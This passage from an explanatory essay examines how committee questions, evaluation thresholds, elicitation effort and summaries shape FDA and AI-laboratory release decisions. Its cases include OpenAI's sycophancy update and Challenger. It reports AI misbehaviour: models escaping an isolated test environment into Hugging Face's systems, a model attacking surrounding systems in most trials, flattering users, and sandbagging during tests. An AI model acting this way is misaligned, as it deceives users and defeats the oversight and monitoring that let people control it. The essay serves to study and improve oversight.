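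The inquiries recommended better records, earlier warning of disagreements and clearer rules on joint documents. None recommended changing who writes the questions, or requiring a return to the committee when the basis for a decision changes. The closest recommendation was HHS OIG's proposal that the FDA define when its new internal council on accelerated approval must advise on a drug, which the FDA did not agree to.

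### How often the agency follows the vote

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined 376 FDA advisory committee meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency departed from the committee's recommendation 22% of the time. In about three-quarters of those cases, the FDA was stricter than the committee.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) studied 409 FDA advisory committee meetings on human drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's action matched 88% of the 298 votes they could compare. It approved new drugs after 97% of favourable votes, but also after about a third of unfavourable ones. On these figures, a favourable vote helps staff who hope for an approval a good deal, though the FDA sometimes approves a drug without one.

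The two studies seem to disagree about which way the FDA leans when it departs from a vote, probably because they cover different kinds of decision and count them differently. Neither rate measures how much a committee influences the agency, because members vote after reading the FDA's own analysis. Researchers also have to interpret the questions to classify votes as for or against approval, because a question may not mention approval, as with aducanumab.

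Nobody seems to have run the cleanest test of wording, which would be to give two similar drug committees the same file with different questions. Pollsters have run a similar test on the public. In a 1940 survey, 62% of Americans said the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a comparable group said it should forbid them. The two answers are logically equivalent. Experts who spend a day on a file and explain their votes aloud are probably harder to sway, and the aducanumab meeting is consistent with this.

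### Plainer questions and fewer votes

The FDA changed some of its habits after aducanumab. At a 2023 meeting on tofersen, a drug for a form of motor neurone disease, staff openly presented their internal disagreements. Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab Falls Hard At Panel Review* suggests that this may have been a lesson from aducanumab. Staff also worded their questions more plainly. In June 2024 they asked the committee that had considered aducanumab whether the data showed that a similar drug, donanemab, worked in the kind of patients studied, and whether its benefits outweighed its risks. Members voted 11–0 in favour on both questions.

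Committees have also met less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's chief drug regulator, said the agency wanted to move away from having panels vote on individual drugs. That year it held several "expert panels", at which invited speakers discussed subjects such as hormone treatment for the menopause but did not vote. In November 2025, four months after the panel on hormone treatment, the FDA announced that it would remove prominent warnings from the treatments.

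If a panel does not vote, a slanted voting question cannot sway it, but the agency also has no vote count to overrule. Influence then passes to the people who choose the speakers and summarize what they said.

### An illustration: three questions for an AI committee

A hypothetical committee of five advises a laboratory on whether to release a new model. The tests are inconclusive. The members put the chance that the model would cause serious harm at 2%, 12%, 16%, 40% and 60%, and all agree that the proposed safeguards would cut that chance by three-quarters. These numbers are invented, as are the standards in the table, which reflect how a careful person might read each question.

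| Question | A member says yes if | Yes–No | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model safe? | the chance of serious harm is below 5% | 1–4 | holds the model back |
| Is there evidence of serious risk? | the chance of serious harm is above 50% | 1–4 | releases it |
| Are the safeguards sufficient? | the chance with safeguards is below 5% | 3–2 | releases it with safeguards |

The first two questions get the same vote but lead to opposite decisions because they put the burden of proof on different parties. "Is it safe?" puts it on the developer, so a missing test counts against release. When the question is "Is there evidence of serious risk?", the burden falls on whoever is worried, and a laboratory that tested very little could honestly answer no.

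The third question seems to fall between the other two, but much depends on what "sufficient" means. The burden of proof stays with the developer if members must be convinced that the safeguards work, but moves to the critics if members only need to find no flaw. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group answers a question of this kind when it judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm. Putting the question this way also assumes that staff have identified the right dangers.

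Members could remove much of the ambiguity by asking staff to put a number on "safe" or "sufficient" before the vote. The final decision could still rest on a question they were never asked, as happened with aducanumab. For example, the committee might vote that the safeguards are insufficient, and the laboratory might then release the model to a few hundred customers, arguing that a limited release will show whether the danger is real. The committee's vote would not settle whether that release is justified, because it covered only the safeguards.

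## Choosing what is tested and what score raises an alarm: laboratory evaluation teams

Each member of the hypothetical AI committee gave a numerical estimate of the chance of serious harm. In a real laboratory, such estimates depend heavily on the evaluation team, which decides what to test, how hard to push the model and what score counts as a warning. The committee can question these choices, but it usually first sees them in a finished report.

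### From a list of dangers to a recommendation

The framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025 lists three "tracked categories", the abilities the company measures in every model the framework covers: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. To join the list, a danger must meet five criteria. It must have a plausible route to harm, be measurable, and be severe. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could do the same damage with the tools of about 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

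The second criterion, that a danger be measurable, gives the evaluation team an unusual kind of influence. A danger counts as measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track it, so a danger that nobody knows how to test stays off the list, however serious it is. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked categories to a second list, the "research categories". It cited physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material, and secrecy, since nobody can fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. OpenAI promises to study the research categories but does not promise to measure them before each release.

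This rule makes sense because a threshold that nobody can measure would mostly lead to arguments. But a committee that sees the same three headings in every report may forget that some risks are left out because they are hard to test, not because they are harmless.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The first version had a Critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would instead handle persuasion through its models' rules of conduct, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz was unconvinced, arguing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a response from society did not relieve OpenAI of responsibility.

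OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back a year later in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and EU legal requirements. The framework also covers any single incident that a model helps to cause and that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, a far lower threshold than the thousands of casualties in the older framework. OpenAI describes three tiers of ability for cyberattacks but none for manipulation, which it prefers to monitor after release. It has set no score for manipulation that could raise an alarm before a launch.

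For each tracked category, staff write a threat model and describe two levels of ability, High and Critical. A model reaches the High level for biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. The year matters because a new model might seem to add almost nothing compared with today's chatbots. Later, when the Safety Advisory Group judges the safeguards, it may consider the risk that other companies' models already pose.

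These levels are described in words, so the evaluation team needs tasks that can serve as proxies for them. Every covered model goes through automated tests. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. OpenAI uses "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, to check whether the automated tests are right. Deep dives take longer, and OpenAI relies on automated tests partly because it now releases models more often.

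The results go to the Group in the Capabilities Report, and the Group can reach three findings:

- The model has crossed a threshold, so OpenAI should put the matching safeguards in place and assess them.
- The model has not crossed a threshold. The Group may conclude this, and recommend no further action, if the automated scores stayed below their indicative thresholds.
- The evidence is insufficient, and staff should carry out a deep dive.

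If the model has crossed a threshold, the Group goes on to rule on the Safeguards Report.

| Choice | Who makes it | Made before the Group meets on the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers to track | leadership, on the Group's recommendation | yes |
| Threat models and levels of ability | staff draft; the Group approves the threat models | yes |
| Automated tests | evaluation team | yes |
| Indicative thresholds | OpenAI; the framework names nobody in particular | yes |
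| How hard to push the model | evaluation team | yes |
| What the Capabilities Report points out | whoever compiles it | yes |
| Crossed, not crossed or deep dive | the Group | no |
| Routes to harm and protections in the Safeguards Report | staff | before the Group's second finding |
| Whether the safeguards are sufficient | the Group | no |

The Group has a say in two of the first six choices. It can also order any further test, but a low score gives it no reason to do so.

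### When a score falls short

Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out a model's full ability, including giving it good tools, clear instructions, enough computing time and several attempts. Suppose a model would score 70 out of 100 on a hacking test with full elicitation. If testers are in a hurry and bring out only four-fifths of its ability, it scores 56.

| Indicative threshold | Result with a score of 56 | Share of its ability that testers must bring out to raise the alarm |
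|---|---|---|
| 60 | not crossed, and perhaps no further review | 86% |
| 55 | crossed, so the review continues | 79% |
| 48 | crossed, so the review continues | 69% |

With a threshold of 60, the Group may never discuss the model's hacking ability in depth, even though nobody has hidden anything from it. A careful team could lower the threshold to allow for ability that its tests miss. If the danger begins at 60 and the testers are confident of bringing out at least four-fifths of a model's ability, they should set the threshold at 0.8 × 60 = 48. This would cause more false alarms. A model with a full score of 50 is below the danger level, but it will cross the threshold if the testers bring out nearly all of its ability. Deciding how many unnecessary reviews to accept to avoid one missed danger is a policy choice, even when an engineer makes it.

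Chance also affects whether a model whose average score is near the threshold raises an alarm. On a test of 100 separate tasks, a model that solves 56% of such tasks on average will still reach a threshold of 60 about a quarter of the time.

When staff design a test, they have to choose whether to score a model on one attempt or several, and this choice can change the result considerably. A model that solves a task 30% of the time on a single try will solve it at least once in five independent tries 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). The 83% figure is more relevant for a hacker who can quietly check whether an attack works, while the 30% figure is more relevant for one whose first failure would set off an alarm.

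In 2024 the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared versions of GPT-4 to measure how large such effects could be. It found that OpenAI's further training had raised the model's success on a set of practical tasks by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's own attempts to improve the result added only 8 points, which could have been chance. Those models are long out of date, but the finding suggests that an outside tester could be wrong to conclude, after a few weeks' work, that a model can't do much better.

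In its framework, OpenAI sensibly tells staff to test with the highest settings and the best supporting software, on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. It treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, staff should find a method that overcomes it or assume a cautiously high score.

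OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic did the same in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections without having established that the model needed them. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model. If a model scores 56 against a threshold of 60, the testers must explain why better testing would not have added four points, which is hard for a team that had to rush.

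### Disputes over testing time

Launch dates limit the time available for elicitation. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week before its launch that May, and that the company had planned the launch party before staff knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

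In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Days later it published the revised framework, and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted the timing. The same month, METR said that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time with simple supporting software, and that it expected that more effort would produce higher scores.

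Much of this comes from anonymous employees, who may have been unhappy for other reasons. OpenAI also has a point about automation, since a computer can run in an afternoon tests that once took a team weeks. But those are tests somebody has already written. The tester who found something in the second month was presumably trying things that were not on any list, and automation shortens that kind of work much less.

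### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-documented failure of this kind involved sycophancy, the researchers' term for telling users what they want to hear, which was not a tracked danger. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage rash decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

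OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks. Automated tests of its behaviour and abilities looked good. Safety tests covered harmful answers and, for major releases, severe risks. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users while the rest kept the old one, and those who got it seemed to like it. One of the training changes had rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI thought this had weakened another signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test therefore partly measured the same user approval that the training had rewarded.

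Some expert testers, whose job was to talk to the model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mainly worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy internally for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of the tests that counted towards a launch decision measured it. The company launched the model because its results were good, despite a few testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

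The staff who chose the measures therefore had more influence on the launch than the staff who talked to the model, although neither group made the decision. A test for sycophancy might have changed the outcome by turning the experts' vague unease into a score that executives could compare with the other scores.

This is OpenAI's own account, given in hindsight. Testers may often feel that a new model is slightly off when nothing is wrong, and OpenAI did not report how often such warnings had been false alarms. If most were, ignoring this one was a more reasonable mistake than it looks.

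Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new versions early and comment on them. It also said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when nobody could measure them well and the A/B test looked good. The public failure led OpenAI to write a sycophancy test within four months, and its report on GPT-5 that August included the scores.

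### What changed between August and November 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was monitoring only the work it considered riskiest. According to Constantin, it was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, so the error weakened a safeguard as well as a report.

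Weeks later, evaluators made a finding with the opposite effect. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a few days of internal tests, together with expert assessments, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by monitoring all use of Astra with tools from 7 August and applying its strictest security to work on the model. Many projects involving Astra were still on hold eleven days later.

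Staff then had to turn "cannot rule out" into a firm answer. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But the model might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did well again and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Human experts also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke through both. By building the second test, staff made it much harder for a sceptical executive to dismiss the first result.

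The judgement about safeguards is easier to criticise. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this condition circular because the company writes the standard and then decides that it has met it. It argues that OpenAI should have published the criteria before judging the model. On 1 September, OpenAI described the two routes to harm that its safeguards had to cover, misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model, but declared the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

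Most of the framework that OpenAI began rewriting in August dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes that followed mostly concern when staff test and what happens if they are wrong.

| | Under the 2025 framework | After the changes of August to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main point of review | before release, and during development for the most dangerous models | before each move from research to internal use to release |
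| What staff test | mainly dangerous abilities, then the safeguards | also whether the model keeps to its limits and how easily people can monitor it |
| Monitoring in research | the work OpenAI thought riskiest | all use of frontier models |
| Outside testers | when OpenAI thinks a model warrants it | also four organisations working inside the company |

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the company's document by 日本時事新聞, describes the November arrangements. Before a model leaves the isolated research environment, staff replay records of real programming work to see how the model behaves. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to do so. This gives ordinary staff a way to bring a matter to the Group without going through the evaluation team.

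Monitoring everything makes the company less dependent on a good estimate of each model's ability. If testers score a model at 56 when it could reach 70, somebody is still watching what it does. New tests still tend to follow failures, as the sycophancy test did. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI wrote a test that tempts a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in more than half the trials, while Astra did so in none.

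The changes did not replace the tracked categories or the descriptions of High and Critical, and OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 wording. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the new practices for training.

The four outside organisations are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under protocols that cover the scope of their work, disputes, conversations with employees and publication. The protocol on scope may matter most, because the company could still choose the question that assessors work on independently.

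### Other laboratories and government testers

The policies of the leading laboratories are similar. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early ones and found that all three aimed to bring out a model's full abilities and typically scheduled tests during training, before release and afterwards. The policies differ more in what counts as an alarm and who responds to it.

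Anthropic's own teams choose the tests. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the teams had to show that a model was unlikely to have reached a dangerous level of capability, even in the hands of an attacker who had stolen it or got round its protections. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the teams had shown this, and informed the board if they went ahead. Version 3 of the policy (February 2026) moved much of the argument into Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and in some cases sends to outside reviewers. These reports are less tied to one launch date, but a model may come out between two of them.

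Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model could reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. This resembles setting the threshold at 48 instead of 60 in the example, but the margin allows for progress between tests as well as for weak elicitation. Internal councils of senior staff review the response to an alert. The framework also defines a dangerous level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, so two well-informed teams disagreed about whether a laboratory could usefully set such a level.

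The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, writes its own tests and has no product to sell, which removes one reason to go easy on a model. But it depends on companies for early access, and it does not certify any model as safe. When it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, they called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

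That counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. It too has tested models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Its political superiors have sometimes chosen what it tests. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for tests of whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points, and that autumn CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models that included such a test, designed by its staff. The laboratories' frameworks contain nothing similar.

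| Tester | Who chooses the tests | What raises an alarm | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | its evaluation team | a score fixed in advance, plus judgement | the chief executive or a designee |
| Anthropic | its own teams | failure to rule out a dangerous ability | company leaders |
| Google DeepMind | its own teams | an early-warning score | company leaders, after review by internal councils |
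| UK AI Security Institute | government scientists | the scientists' judgement | the company |
| CAISI | government staff, sometimes on instructions | the staff's judgement | the company, unless officials with legal powers step in |

None of the five lets its testers decide on a release. The government institutes have the most freedom to choose their tests but the least control over how much time and access they get. A laboratory's own team has the access but works for the company that wants the release.

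### Fixed tests also bind executives

Fixed tests seem to give power to the staff who write them, but their defenders argue that the alternative is worse. Without fixed tests, a chief executive worried about a competitor's launch date could try a promising model for an hour and decide that it seemed fine. A threshold set months earlier, before anyone knew which model would reach it, is harder to dispute. It also restrains the testers, who cannot quietly raise the threshold for a model they like or lower it for one they distrust.

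Astra is fairly good evidence for this view. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to find that its new model fell just short of Critical, but it applied a definition from April 2025, delayed parts of the work and, by its own account, accepted a major setback to its research. The Hugging Face breach would have made any company more careful that summer, so the written threshold probably wasn't the only reason for OpenAI's caution. But the threshold gave the evaluators a specific claim to prove and made the consequences of proving it hard to avoid.

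The rule attached to a threshold determines how binding it is. OpenAI calls its thresholds indicative, and the Group makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are. Members can therefore act on a danger the tests did not detect, but they can also explain away a high score. OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must say so publicly, keep its protections stronger than the rival's and find that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk.

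With the GPT-4o update, good scores gave executives a reason to go ahead despite the testers' doubts. Executives are restrained by a rule that bad scores stop a launch. But if good scores are enough to approve one, the rule mainly restrains testers who have noticed something the tests don't cover. Under OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative evidence, bad scores would still stop a launch, but good scores would no longer always be enough to approve one, if the people in charge are willing to delay a launch because a tester thinks something feels off.

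## Selecting and summarising the evidence

A tester who suspects that something is wrong seldom tells the decision body in person. She writes it in a report, someone condenses the report into a page, and the members read the page. Both the tester and the person who writes the summary can leave things out. Members know this, and often know roughly what their staff want, so they can allow for omissions. How much they can still learn depends on whether staff report test results or make claims that nobody can check.

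### Claims that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert who knows a fact and a decision maker who can learn it only from the expert. Suppose an evaluation team knows how strictly a laboratory should treat a new model, on a scale from 0 to 100. Before the team reports, the committee considers every value equally likely. The committee wants the rules to match the right value, while the team always wants them 10 points stricter. Each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the rules and what it wants.

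Suppose a team reports a number from 0 to 100 and wants the committee to respond as if the finding were 10 points higher than it is. If the committee believed every number, a team that found 40 would report 50. The committee would expect this and subtract 10, so the team would report 60, and so on. The committee can believe a vaguer report, in which the team says only "low" for values up to 30 or "high" for anything above. The committee then responds with the middle of the range, 15 or 65. A team that found 20 would like a response of 30, which is closer to 15, so it truthfully says "low". A team that found 50 would like 60, so it truthfully says "high". A team that found exactly 30 would like 40, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no preference between them. The team has no reason to lie when it reports this way, but the committee can't tell 35 from 95.

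More generally, let b be the gap between what the two sides want. A team whose finding lies on the boundary between two ranges must like both responses equally, which makes each range 4b longer than the one below it. With N ranges, the lowest has a length of (100 − 2bN(N − 1))/N, which must be above zero for the arrangement to work. For two ranges, b must therefore be below 25. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) gives the same cut-off, a quarter of the scale, beyond which the expert's reports convey nothing.

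| Gap between team and committee | Most informative set of ranges | Committee's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the exact value | 0 |
| 2 | 0–4, 4–16, 16–36, 36–64, 64–100 | 8 |
| 5 | 0–13, 13–47, 47–100 | 13 |
| 10 | 0–30, 30–100 | 18 |
| 20 | 0–10, 10–100 | 25 |
| 25 or more | 0–100 | 29 |

The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) rises quickly as the team's goals start to differ from the committee's, so even a small difference makes the team a good deal less able to inform the committee.

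The ranges in the table are narrowest at the lax end. A team known for its caution can be precise when it reports that a model is fairly harmless, because it has the least reason to make that up. Its warnings are less precise because it would want to give them even if the evidence were weaker. The pattern is reversed for a team that wants a quick release, and the committee learns most from that team's warnings.

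The team's bias does not make the rules stricter on average. With a gap of 10, the committee chooses 15 in 30% of cases and 65 in 70%. This averages 50, as it would if the committee knew every value. Vague reports still leave both sides worse off. The committee can protect itself only if it knows the gap. If it wrongly believes the team is neutral, the team can add 10 points to nearly every report and get what it wants. The model also covers only a single report, whereas staff who advise the same members for years have a reputation to lose and can often show their data.

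### Honest results from a chosen test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies someone who cannot hide or distort a test's result but can choose the test. In its example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would convict 30 defendants in 100. The prosecutor does better with one that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An implicated defendant then has exactly a one-half chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts 60 in 100, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

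The same reasoning applies to a release decision. Suppose a new model has a 60% chance of being safe, and a committee approves a release only if it puts that chance at 80% or more. The table shows what happens, on average, to 100 such models.

| Test | Models approved | Unsafe models among them |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| perfect | 60 | 0 |
| passes every safe model and 37.5% of unsafe ones | 75 | 15 |

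The lenient test passes all 60 safe models and 15 of the 40 unsafe ones. Of the 75 that pass, exactly 80% are safe, so the committee approves them all. Staff who want releases therefore get approval 75% of the time, compared with 60% for a perfect test. Staff who want delay can run no test, because the committee won't approve a model that it thinks has only a 60% chance of being safe. The choice of test can move the approval rate anywhere from 0% to 75%, even though the members know how good the test is, interpret its result correctly and have not been misled.

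The committee also does no better with the lenient test than if it rejected every model. Its 80% bar means that it weighs one unsafe release as heavily as four safe ones, so the harm from 15 unsafe releases cancels the benefit of 60 safe ones. Oregon's school officials took the whole gain from a new budget in much the same way, by asking for the most that voters would accept. If the committee could convincingly insist on 95%, staff who wanted releases would have to design a better test, and the committee would approve about 63 models, only three of them unsafe.

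A lack of test results can also favour release. If the committee started out 85% confident that a model was safe, it would approve the model untested, so staff who wanted a release would have a reason to avoid testing. Staff who wanted delay would design a harsh test that failed every unsafe model and many safe ones. They could bring the committee's confidence just below its bar for approval almost 75% of the time.

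These conclusions depend heavily on staff reporting every result. If staff quietly run the lenient test twice and report only the better outcome, an unsafe model now passes 61% of the time, assuming the two runs are independent (1 − 0.625² ≈ 0.61). About 84 models in 100 pass, and only 71% of those are safe. A committee unaware of the second run would approve all the models that pass, though it would reject them all if it knew. Requiring staff to report failed and repeated tests therefore matters as much here as the quality of the test.

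The lenient test is worth designing because the decision is yes-or-no. *On the Price of Transparency* finds that in the strictness-scale example, where the committee can adjust its response by degrees, a biased expert who commits to a test in advance will choose a fully accurate one. The expert can't raise average strictness, so he gains only by reducing errors. A committee that can set conditions of any strictness may therefore get better tests from the same staff than one that can only approve or reject.

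Voting gives the designer another way to influence the decision, as Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara showed in *Persuading Voters* (2016). Suppose every model has one of three flaws, each equally likely, and each of three members worries about a different one. A member gains 1 point from a release, unless the model has the flaw she worries about, in which case she loses 3. Without a test, each member expects to lose a third of a point from a release, so she votes no. Staff then run a perfectly accurate test that identifies the flaw. Whichever flaw it is, the two members who don't worry about it vote yes. Every model passes by two votes to one, and each member loses an average of a third of a point per release. If the committee required unanimity, no model would pass.

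Evaluation teams do not design tests with this much foresight, because they seldom know the share of unsafe models or the exact threshold members have in mind. The numbers show how far an honest choice of test could move a decision, which may be further than readers expect.

### The night before the Challenger launch

A warning can also fail because of who passes it on. The best-documented case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers investigated the loss and published its report that June.

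Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly to hold back the hot gas inside. Given the forecast, the joints would be at about 29°F (−2°C) at launch. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and more gas had got past the seals on that flight than on any other. On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol recommended waiting for at least 53°F in a telephone conference with NASA managers.

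The managers came from the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. One of them, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Another, Lawrence Mulloy, found the data inconclusive and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for delay until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four Thiokol managers made the decision without the engineers, and the company faxed NASA a recommendation to launch.

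NASA had four levels of responsibility for a launch, numbered from the top down, with the contractors at Level IV.

| Level | Who | What they knew of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Thiokol's engineers and managers | all of it |
| III | Marshall's booster managers | that Thiokol had objected and then withdrawn |
| II | Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager in Houston | nothing |
| I | Jesse Moore, the official who gave final approval | nothing |

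Stanley Reinartz, the senior Marshall manager in the conference, told the center's director about the discussion but did not tell Aldrich. He testified that the matter had been settled at his level and that the launch broke no rule. The Rogers Commission judged it "highly unlikely" that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. Aldrich and Moore also did not know that Mulloy had placed a formal constraint on launches in 1985 because of the joint, then waived it before each flight.

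Managers did this filtering, first at Thiokol and then at Marshall. The engineers had no vote and no way to reach the people who did. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself to accommodate a major customer. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the original advice to delay deserved more trust because a contractor that wants to please NASA has little motive to invent a reason for delay.

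But the evidence that reached the conference was also badly selected. Participants compared temperatures only for the seven flights whose O-rings had shown heat damage. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage and found damage on all four flights below 65°F, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Anyone in the conference could have made this comparison with data that Thiokol and NASA already had. It might have persuaded the sceptics, although judging the risk at the forecast 29°F would still have meant guessing far outside the range of experience.

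The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a less damning account of the managers in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that they mostly followed NASA's rules, after years in which engineers and managers had come to accept some damage to the joints as normal. If she is right, Reinartz was applying an ordinary rule, that managers report upwards only the problems they have not resolved, rather than suppressing a warning he believed. The same rule in an AI laboratory would keep a tester's objection from the safety committee once her manager thought he had answered it.

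### What METR could see and what it could publish

A company can also decide what outsiders learn from its staff's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the development of new models at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the terms of the assessment. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers, though it could refuse individual requests. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything not already public.

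Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The public part of their evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, which had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other assumptions about task difficulty give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A summary could truthfully give 1.1, 2 or 12 as a measure of acceleration, but readers could reconcile these figures only if they knew what each one measured.

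Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had reserved the right to disclose when a redaction affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether it supports the conclusion. For instance, METR attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, but Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for thinking so are among the redactions. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the full version.

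Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. According to Brinsa, he also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive. This defence is reasonable, since a description of what makes research faster also shows others how to speed up theirs. However, companies are therefore likely to be most reluctant to release the most useful evidence on this subject.

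Anthropic's own *Risk Report* of August 2026 is a more awkward case for the company. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

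The difference mattered because, as Cotra explains, the safety policy Anthropic adopted in July sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. The company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at that rate and AI is a plausible cause. "Not yet by a factor of 2" therefore works much like one of Crawford and Sobel's ranges. It is true of both 1.2 and 1.97, and a reader with no other information might guess 1.5.

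METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report had understated the acceleration. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

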